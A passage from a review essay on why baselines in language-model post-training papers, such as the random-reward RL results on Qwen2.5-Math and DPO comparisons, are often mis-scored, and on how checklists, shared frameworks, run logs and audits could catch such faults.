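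Their comparison also has a weakness, because the last column of the table subtracts a score measured in one setup from a score measured in another. The same mismatch makes judge scores from two papers incomparable. A better test might raise the trained model's score as well as the starting model's, leaving much of the gain intact. The official Qwen figures also come from prompts with worked examples, which most of the criticized papers did not use, and Chandak and colleagues acknowledge that this is not entirely fair. The critique therefore shows that the size of the gains is unknown, not that they are zero. Measuring the gains would require scoring both models in the same careful setup, which is now possible for *Spurious Rewards* because its authors have released their models.

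### The authors' reply and the random-reward dispute

Shao and colleagues had stated which prompt they used and warned that the starting model was very sensitive to it. In a follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, they examined why papers report different baselines. Adding the sentence "Let's solve this using Python" raised the untrained 7B model's score by 15.0 points. Meaningless Latin placeholder text raised it by 19.4 points over the default prompt, more than any established prompt they tried.

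They presented this as a further oddity of Qwen models and reported that their main findings held across several prompts. But the result also supports the critics, because it suggests that a change of prompt could achieve nearly as much as random-reward training. Adding 19.4 points to the original starting score gives 68.8, two points below the model trained with random rewards.

The two sides disagree less than the argument suggests. When the paper first came out, Nathan Lambert, one of its authors, wrote in the Interconnects newsletter post *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* that much small-scale work of this kind is partly about formatting. Shao and colleagues write in the February 2026 abstract that random rewards can produce large gains that "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

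Researchers still dispute why random rewards change anything. Shao and colleagues point to Qwen2.5-Math's tendency to write Python code in its solutions, although it can't run the code. Solutions with code were right 60.9 percent of the time, and those without it 28.0 percent. Code appeared in about 65 percent of answers before training and more than 90 percent afterwards. If those accuracies had stayed fixed, a rise to 90 percent would have added about 8 points, and using code every time would have added 11.5. The reported gain was 21.4 points, so something else must have improved too, perhaps formatting.

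They attribute the increase in code to clipping in GRPO, the training algorithm. Random rewards raise each token's probability about as often as they lower it, so the effects should cancel. With a clipping limit of 20 percent, however, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 in one round before clipping removes the incentive to raise it further. A token with a probability of 0.9 never reaches its limit of 1.08, because a probability cannot exceed 1. Training therefore tends to strengthen whatever the model already does often.

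Oertell, Zhan and colleagues tested four algorithms with random rewards. Scores stayed flat with RLOO and REBEL, which do not clip, but changed considerably with PPO and GRPO. GRPO improved the model with one seed and made it worse with another, so a single run with random rewards is weak evidence. However, Shao and colleagues got similar gains when they varied how often the random reward was given, so their main result is unlikely to have come from one lucky run.

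Other researchers suspect that Qwen had seen the test questions before. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the unreliable results to contaminated data, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces them to memorization shortcuts inside the network. One of Shao and colleagues' results fits this explanation. Random and incorrect rewards added about 10 points on the 2024 AIME questions, but weak and spurious rewards changed scores by only −0.4 to 4.5 points on the 2025 questions, which are newer than the model's training data.

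### When the surprising results hold

In *Mirage or Method?* (2025, published at ICLR 2026), Wu, Wang and colleagues argue that random rewards, single examples and similar shortcuts work only when the model is already good at the task, whether or not it has seen the test questions.

They measured this with pass@$k$, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is right. If 4 of 16 samples are right, pass@4 is $1 - \binom{12}{4}/\binom{16}{4}$, or 73 percent, although a single attempt succeeds only 25 percent of the time. To look for contamination, they gave each model the first part of a question and checked whether it could complete the rest word for word. Given the first 60 percent, Qwen2.5-7B completed 21.2 percent of MATH-500 questions exactly and Llama-3.1-8B completed 3.8 percent. Neither could complete any of the "Operation" puzzles, which are reasoning problems built on invented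 rules, but both had a high pass@$k$ on them.

| Model and test | Already good at it? | Before training | Correct rewards | Random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MATH-500 | Yes | 40.8 | 71.0 | 57.5 |
| Qwen, Operation | Yes | 27.2 | 82.4 | 53.6 |
| Qwen, BBH (mixed reasoning) | No | 45.2 | 62.7 | 32.7 |
| Llama, MATH-500 | No | 32.5 | 38.6 | 26.8 |
| Llama, Operation | Yes | 60.4 | 76.0 | 69.2 |

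Random rewards helped both models on Operation, which suggests that contamination is not the only explanation. Training on one example followed a similar pattern, raising Qwen to 65.2 on MATH-500 but leaving Llama at 30.3, slightly below its starting score.

But this study's starting score has the same problem. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.6 for Qwen2.5-7B on MATH-500, far above this study's 40.8 and also above the 57.5 that the model reached with random rewards. A high pass@$k$ and a low score on single attempts could also mean that the model often gets the right answer but presents it badly. Formatting can't fully explain the results on the Operation puzzles, however, because a reward for format alone raised Qwen only to 37.2.

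The comparison between correct and random rewards is more reliable than the gains from training, because it does not depend on the score before training. Wu and colleagues scored both trained models the same way, and the model trained with correct rewards scored 13.5 points higher on MATH-500 and 28.8 points higher on the Operation puzzles.

### What carries over to preference optimization

The same reasoning applies to comparisons between DPO and its variants. If a team scores the SFT model too low, every method's gain over SFT looks too large, but the order of the trained methods stays the same. The error matters most when the team claims that preference training helped at all. It could come from a wrong chat template, if preference training taught the model to cope with that template.

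Chat benchmarks do not require a boxed answer, so the most common formatting fault in the mathematics papers does not affect them directly. It does matter when a paper tests DPO on mathematics, as in Li's study. Chat benchmarks also have more prompts, so random variation in sampling affects their scores less. Each of AlpacaEval 2's 805 prompts is worth 0.12 points, compared with 3.3 for an AIME question.

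Sampling settings remain a concern for chat. *RainbowPO* used a temperature of 0.7 on AlpacaEval, as several other projects did, but with a top-p of 0.1. At that top-p, the most likely token is the only candidate whenever its probability is at least 10 percent, so the model hardly samples at all. Two papers that both report a temperature of 0.7 could therefore generate their answers quite differently.

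Length is a greater problem for preference optimization than for mathematics, because methods differ in how long they make a model's answers, and this can change which method wins. The experiment by Singhal and colleagues suggests a useful control for DPO, which is to train an extra model on the same pairs but always label the longer response as chosen. If that model scores about as well as the one trained on the real labels, the win rate is not evidence that the model learned anything from the real labels beyond writing longer answers.

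Random labels would make another cheap control, and DPO should pass it more easily than GRPO. Write $u$ for a pair's gap in log-ratios multiplied by $\beta$. If each label is a coin toss, the expected loss is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(u) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(-u),$$

which is lowest at $u = 0$, where training starts. DPO has no clipping to upset this balance, so on average it should stay near the reference policy. If a DPO model trained on random labels still beat the SFT model by several points, the team would have reason to suspect the scoring, or some effect of training unrelated to preferences. PPO and GRPO do clip, and some teams now use GRPO for preference training, so a random-reward run would be especially informative there.

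## Proposals for reporting standards, tested on the known cases

Random-label controls and reported learning rates help only when teams provide them, so conferences and researchers have proposed several rules to make good practice less voluntary. The weak baselines in the earlier sections are a useful test of these rules because most have been traced to a likely cause.

### What the proposals require

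The best-known rule is the paper checklist of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. It has 16 questions, and NeurIPS rejects any submission that lacks it, without review. Authors answer each question yes, no or n/a. They should support a yes by pointing to the relevant part of the paper. They may answer no if they give a reason, and a no is not generally grounds for rejection. The completed checklist appears with the published paper.

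Question 6 matters most for baselines. As printed in *BECON* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, it covers all training and test details "necessary to understand the results", such as the hyperparameters, how the authors chose them, and the type of optimizer. The important details belong in the main text, and the rest can go in an appendix or the code. Other questions concern error bars, the versions of existing code and data, and the commands for reproducing the main results, explicitly including the baselines. Authors should also disclose whether the project took more computing than the reported experiments, for example because of failed runs.

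Two other checklists come closer to the problem of unequal tuning. ACL's *Reproducibility Checklist*, used in computational linguistics in 2021, covers the exact number of training and evaluation runs, the bounds of each hyperparameter, the best configuration and the criterion for choosing it. The checklist for the AutoML 2026 conference, which appears in *Multi-objective Hyperparameter Optimization with Expert Priors* (2025), has a question on whether all the methods in a comparison had the same evaluation protocol, including available resources.

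The budget curve of Dodge and colleagues relates the expected best score to the number of settings tried. According to *Reproducibility in NLP* (Magnusson, Smith and Dodge, 2023), the language-processing conference EMNLP asked for this curve or an equivalent on its 2020 form, but a year later it accepted any summary statistic, such as a mean with an error bar.

REFORMS and datasheets are meant for machine learning in general. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (Keita and Homan, 2026) describes REFORMS as a 32-item checklist that 19 researchers from computer science, social science and biomedicine agreed on. The checklist covers data leakage (test material in the training data), evaluation design and uncertainty. A datasheet is a structured document that explains why a dataset's makers built it, what it contains and how they collected it.

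Two releases from 2026 deal specifically with post-training. Li published oxRL, a framework in which 51 algorithms share the same model loading, data handling and evaluation. To add a method, a researcher writes only its loss function. The protocol includes the statistical tests. Mahadik and colleagues released the records of their DPO sweeps, with settings, training costs and scores on eleven benchmarks for intermediate and final checkpoints.

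Keita and Homan go further and propose that conferences require signed run records. Software outside the authors' control would monitor each run, and an independent service would sign a record of the run's code, configuration and scores with a key the authors do not hold. The service would also count every monitored run, including failed ones. Authors could still train models outside the system and hide those runs.

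### The proposals against the failures

Six documented cases serve as the test:

- unequal search: up to 48 combinations for SimPO and 12 for DPO in the SimPO paper
- wrong settings for a rival: SimPO at $\beta = 0.1$ in Li's study
- software fault: the gradients that DeepSpeed lost
- labelling error: the corrupted scores in UltraFeedback
- mis-scored starting model: Qwen2.5-Math-7B in *Spurious Rewards*
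- substituted judge: AlpacaEval 2 scores from GPT-4 Turbo and DeepSeek-V3, if somebody put them in one table

In the table, "prevent" means a team following the rule would not have published the distorted comparison. "Reveal" means readers could have found the problem from what the rule requires teams to publish. "Miss" means the rule would have done neither.

| Proposal | Unequal search | Wrong settings for a rival | Software fault | Labelling error | Mis-scored starting model | Substituted judge |
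|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS checklist | Reveal | Reveal | Miss | Miss | Miss | Reveal |
| Budget curves for both methods | Prevent | Reveal | Miss | Miss | Miss | Miss |
| REFORMS | May reveal | May reveal | Miss | Miss | May reveal | May reveal |
| Datasheets | Miss | Miss | Miss | Miss | Miss | Miss |
| Shared framework with fixed tests | Prevent | Miss | Prevent if one-sided | Miss | Miss | Prevent |
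| All run logs, with saved answers | Reveal | Reveal | Miss | Miss | Reveal | Reveal |
| Signed run records | Reveal | Miss | Miss | Miss | Miss | Reveal |

The proposals work best against unequal search, though only budget curves and a shared framework would have prevented it. The framework does so by giving every method the same single setting, which is how SimPO came to run at a $\beta$ meant for DPO. A budget curve would have exposed the problem, because a method with one run has a curve with one point. But a curve drawn from 50 runs in the wrong range would look normal.

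Almost every proposal misses unknown software faults, because researchers can't report a fault they don't know about. A signed record would have certified the faulty score as genuine. A shared framework would have helped in the DeepSpeed case, but only because the fault affected one side of the comparison. Stating the software version would help only after someone had found the fault. The independent rerun that Limozin and colleagues recommend is the best safeguard before publication.

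A datasheet for UltraFeedback would not have revealed the labelling errors, because it would have described how GPT-4 was supposed to rate the responses, not the individual scores that came out wrong. A good one would still have specified which scoring rule produced the pairs. The leakage items in REFORMS might also have prompted somebody to remove the TruthfulQA questions from UltraFeedback earlier.

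Evaluating every method the same way does not guarantee a correct starting score. In Li's framework, the untrained 3B model scored 10.7 percent on grade-school mathematics under the exact-format rule and 62.9 percent under the flexible one. Li applied the same rule to every method, so the comparison between them was fair, but any gain over the untrained model would depend mostly on formatting. Readers can see this because Li published both scores.

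A substituted judge is less of a problem if the team only needs to rank its own runs. Mahadik and colleagues ranked nine DPO settings with two different judges at each model size, and the two rankings correlated at 0.90 or higher from 1.7B upwards, but at −0.27 at 0.6B.

### Why a truthful answer can hide a weak baseline

*BECON* answers yes to question 6 and adds one sentence pointing to a section and two appendices. That is a normal and proper answer. It tells readers where to find the settings, but fully described settings can still be bad.

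Li could truthfully answer yes, since the study's configuration table lists $\beta = 0.1$ for SimPO. So could Meng and colleagues, who printed every search range, including the much larger one for their own method. A team with the DeepSpeed fault could truthfully report a batch size of 64 without knowing that most of the batch had no effect. Before Li found the seed fault, the truthful answer to the question about error bars would also have been yes, even though the error bars were zero.

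The AutoML question about equal resources is better, but Li could also have truthfully answered yes to it, because every DPO variant ran at one setting with five seeds.

Hyperparameter questions can miss settings copied from earlier work. Magnusson and colleagues found that 22 percent of submissions answered n/a to every hyperparameter question. Some authors explained that they trained no models or took their hyperparameters from earlier work. A team that copies DPO's $\beta$ from another paper might also answer n/a, even though the copied value could be the main reason its baseline is weak.

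A question that asks for a number would be harder to answer by just referring to another section. For each method, authors could state how many settings they tried, over what ranges, and whether the best value was at the edge of its range. NeurIPS already asks about computing time for the whole project, so asking authors to break it down by method would be a small change. Readers could then see whether the search was unequal without calculating the number of settings from the entries in an appendix, though this would not settle whether the comparison is fair.

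### Whether checklists change practice

Magnusson and colleagues analyzed 10,405 completed checklists from four language-processing conferences in 2020 and 2021. They compared the answers with a hand check of 50 papers from 2018, before the checklist existed, and found higher reporting for eight of ten items. But authors tend to overstate what they report. At NeurIPS 2019, 38.8 percent of submissions claimed to include code, but at least one reviewer confirmed this for only 27.7 percent.

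Reporting hardly changed from one conference to the next after that first increase. Fewer than half of the submissions gave the number of hyperparameter search trials. In 4.5 to 7.3 percent of submissions at each conference, authors answered yes to every question. The acceptance rates for these submissions were 3 to 10 percentage points below average. Magnusson and colleagues suspect that some of these authors answered yes just to complete the form.

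A much larger study found no general effect from checklists and guidelines. In *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026) used a language model to check 56,800 papers from five conferences for seven kinds of documentation, such as code, dataset splits and experimental setup. The share of empirical papers with both open code and open data rose from 11 percent in 2014 to 64 percent in 2024, but the rise began before the checklists. The team compared the trend for each kind of documentation at each conference before and after the checklist or guideline came in. Only 15 of the 35 trends became steeper, slightly fewer than expected by chance.

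This is weaker evidence against checklists than it sounds. Open datasets were already so widely used that growth in their use had to slow. ICML had only two years of papers after introducing its checklist, and ICLR never had one, only an optional statement. The study also left out supplementary files, where teams often put their search ranges. At NeurIPS, the first of the five to introduce a checklist, five of the seven trends did become steeper.

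The clearest change there was in the share of papers describing their hardware, which had been rising by 0.8 percentage points a year and then rose by 11.7. So a specific question can probably change what authors write, at least when the honest answer is harmless. Admitting that a rival method got one run and one's own got 24 is less comfortable than naming a graphics processor, so a new question about the number of runs might not work as well.

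### A filled-in baseline description

The twelve items that determine a baseline's score can serve as a reporting form. The table below fills it in for Li's DPO baseline on the 1.5B model, which the paper describes in more detail than most, using the runs with working seeds. The last row goes beyond the twelve items, which are enough to reproduce a score but do not show how hard the team tried to find a better one.

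| Item | Entry | Still needed for an exact rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, presumably also the reference policy | Exact revision of the weights |
| Data and labeller | Pairs that the model generated from 7,473 GSM8K training problems | Sampling settings and the rule for labelling a response as chosen |
| Loss | Standard DPO, no added terms | Nothing |
| Learning rate and optimizer | 1e-6; AdamW (0.9, 0.95), weight decay 0.01; cosine schedule, 10% warm-up | Nothing |
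| β | 0.1, multiplying the difference in log-ratios | Nothing |
| Batch size | 8: one GPU, one pair at a time, eight accumulation steps | Nothing |
| Epochs | 3, with 400 micro-batches in each | Whether a micro-batch is one pair or eight |
| Rule for choosing the run | Mean of all seeds at one fixed setting | Confirmation that the scores come from the last checkpoint |
| Seeds | 3; mean 49.1%, range 48.2% to 49.6% | The seed numbers |
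| Software version | oxRL with DeepSpeed, ZeRO stage 3, 16-bit precision | Commit of oxRL; versions of DeepSpeed and PyTorch; any offloading |
| Sampling settings | Most probable token; eight worked examples in the prompt | Maximum answer length |
| Judge | None; exact-format match on 1,319 problems with the Language Model Evaluation Harness | Version of the harness |
| Search | 1 setting for DPO and 1 for each rival | Nothing |

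Li released the configuration files, which may supply several of the missing details. Still, filling in the form shows that the size of a micro-batch is ambiguous, which is easy to overlook in the paper. If a micro-batch is one pair, as the batch-size entry suggests, an epoch has 400 pairs and the run has 150 updates. If it is a full batch of eight, an epoch has 3,200 pairs and the run has 1,200 updates. Someone who guessed wrong would train DPO for eight times as long as intended, or an eighth as long, while matching every other number in the table.

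The software row matters because "trained with oxRL" does not show whether the code came from before or after Li fixed the seed fault. Li made the fix partway through the project, and an earlier commit would produce three identical runs.

### Costs and objections

Filling in such a form takes little more than copying values from a configuration file, but showing that the baseline is well tuned takes a lot of compute. The sweep of three methods by Ahrabian and colleagues took about 86,000 GPU-hours, or roughly $258,000 at $3 an hour. The DPO experiments of Mahadik and colleagues took 11,849 GPU-hours, or roughly $35,500. Li's whole study took only about 235 GPU-hours, or $705, because it used mostly small models and skipped the tuning.

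A rule based on the expensive studies could shut out small groups, but a useful sweep can be much smaller. At the training times that Liao and colleagues measured, one DPO run takes about 32 GPU-hours, so 12 settings would take 384 GPU-hours, or about $1,150 at Li's price. Stopping all but the best three runs after 30 percent of training would reduce that to about $550, plus the cost of judging.

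Dividing a small budget fairly requires no extra runs. A group with enough compute for 24 runs could give 12 to the baseline instead of using 23 on its own method. Its method's best score would probably be a little lower, but the comparison would be much easier to believe. Conferences could therefore require every team to disclose its search and give the baseline at least as many tries as its own method, without setting a minimum number of runs.

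Released logs can reduce the number of training runs needed. Mahadik and colleagues used theirs to simulate different search strategies without training more models, and found that adaptive searches can beat random search if the budget is large enough. Other researchers can run similar simulations from released logs, but they still have to tune DPO for their own model and data.

A more serious drawback of shared frameworks is that one bug can affect every method run in them. Li's seed fault affected both SFT and the preference methods because they all used the same data loader. At 0.5B, DPO and SFT had the same score, 33.97 percent, despite their different losses. This was probably a coincidence, since their scores differed at larger sizes, but a bug that ignored the loss function would also produce identical scores. If most of the field adopted one framework, there would be fewer independent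 results to expose such a bug.

A standard can also make one idea of fairness, such as equal settings or an equal number of tries, hard to question. The design of a framework adds bias too, since a two-stage method such as Pre-DPO does not fit a framework that treats each method as just a loss function.

Complete run logs let readers choose how to compare methods, which is their main advantage over a prescribed protocol. If a team publishes the score, settings and GPU-hours of every run for every method, readers can compare the methods at an equal number of runs or equal GPU-hours. But somebody has to do that analysis, and most readers of a paper will look only at the table of results.

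### Who could enforce a standard

Reviewers are the obvious people to check how baselines are reported, but they have little time and no duty to look everywhere the details might be. In its main track handbook, NeurIPS (2026) requires the checklist but only encourages authors to submit code, and it does not require reviewers to read the supplementary material. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020) reports that in the conference's first trial of a checklist for submissions, 34 percent of reviewers found the answers useful for judging a paper. Reviewers could still ask how many hyperparameter settings were tried for the baseline and whether the best value was at the edge of the range. Authors may include new results in their replies, and there is often time for a few more baseline runs.

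Conferences have more power because they can refuse to publish a paper until its authors fix a problem. One small conference, STAI-X 2026, has tried this with the help of AI agents. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (Dong, Zhang and Zheng, 2026) describes how the agents examined 133 tables and figures from 36 accepted papers. Authors first stated which results their code could reproduce, and under what conditions. After human review, the audit raised 20 issues in ten papers, including missing implementations and code that did not match the paper. Each paper's authors had to resolve its issues before publication, and all 20 were closed.

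The audit was better at finding missing or inconsistent code than at confirming scores. In the first round, 85 of the 133 checks produced no fresh output, and the agents excused 68 of these for reasons such as private data or long running times. Each check was limited to 30 minutes, which might be enough to retrain Li's 1.5B baseline on suitable hardware, but an 8B DPO run takes hours. For a paper like SimPO's, such an audit could compare the scripts and logs with the stated search but could not repeat the search.

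Authors' statements also affect what an audit finds. When Dong and colleagues repeated the first round on the ten papers with issues, the agents asked for action on 58 percent of results if they had the authors' completed forms and 72 percent if the forms were blank. Some of that difference is legitimate, because a declared limitation needs no repair, but authors could learn to declare more limitations. NeurIPS tried a related idea in 2024. The prompt in *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (2024) has a language model compare authors' checklist answers with the paper's text. Dong and colleagues cite a test in which rewriting the checklist explanations improved this assistant's assessments, although the papers had not changed.

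Volunteers can check far more papers once the papers are public. A summary of Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* describes a 19-day event in which 1,221 people used coding agents to test claims from 2,226 papers. An automated judge counted 266 papers (12 percent) as fully reproduced and found at least one false or contested claim in 23 percent. Independent teams got conflicting results for 242 papers, so a failed reproduction doesn't prove a paper wrong, but it is a reason to look more closely. NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* announces an official reproducibility track and describes careful failures to reproduce a result as genuine contributions.

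Stricter procedures do not always help. Keita and Homan cite a study of nearly 750 machine learning papers at four security conferences. It found that committees that check submitted code made no significant difference to whether code was available or worked. Submitting code to these committees is usually optional, which may be part of the reason.

The organizations that run benchmarks could deal with the scoring faults more easily than any conference. The host of a chat benchmark could require each score to come with the saved answers, the sampling settings and the dated version of the judge. If the judge changed, the host could score all the old answers again, so nobody would have to compare scores given by GPT-4 Turbo with scores given by DeepSeek-V3. The host of a mathematics benchmark could score the untrained models itself with several prompts and publish the best result as the starting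 point. A host would not normally see how a team tuned its models, but if teams had to submit their answers for scoring, it could count how many versions of each method a team submitted before choosing one to report.
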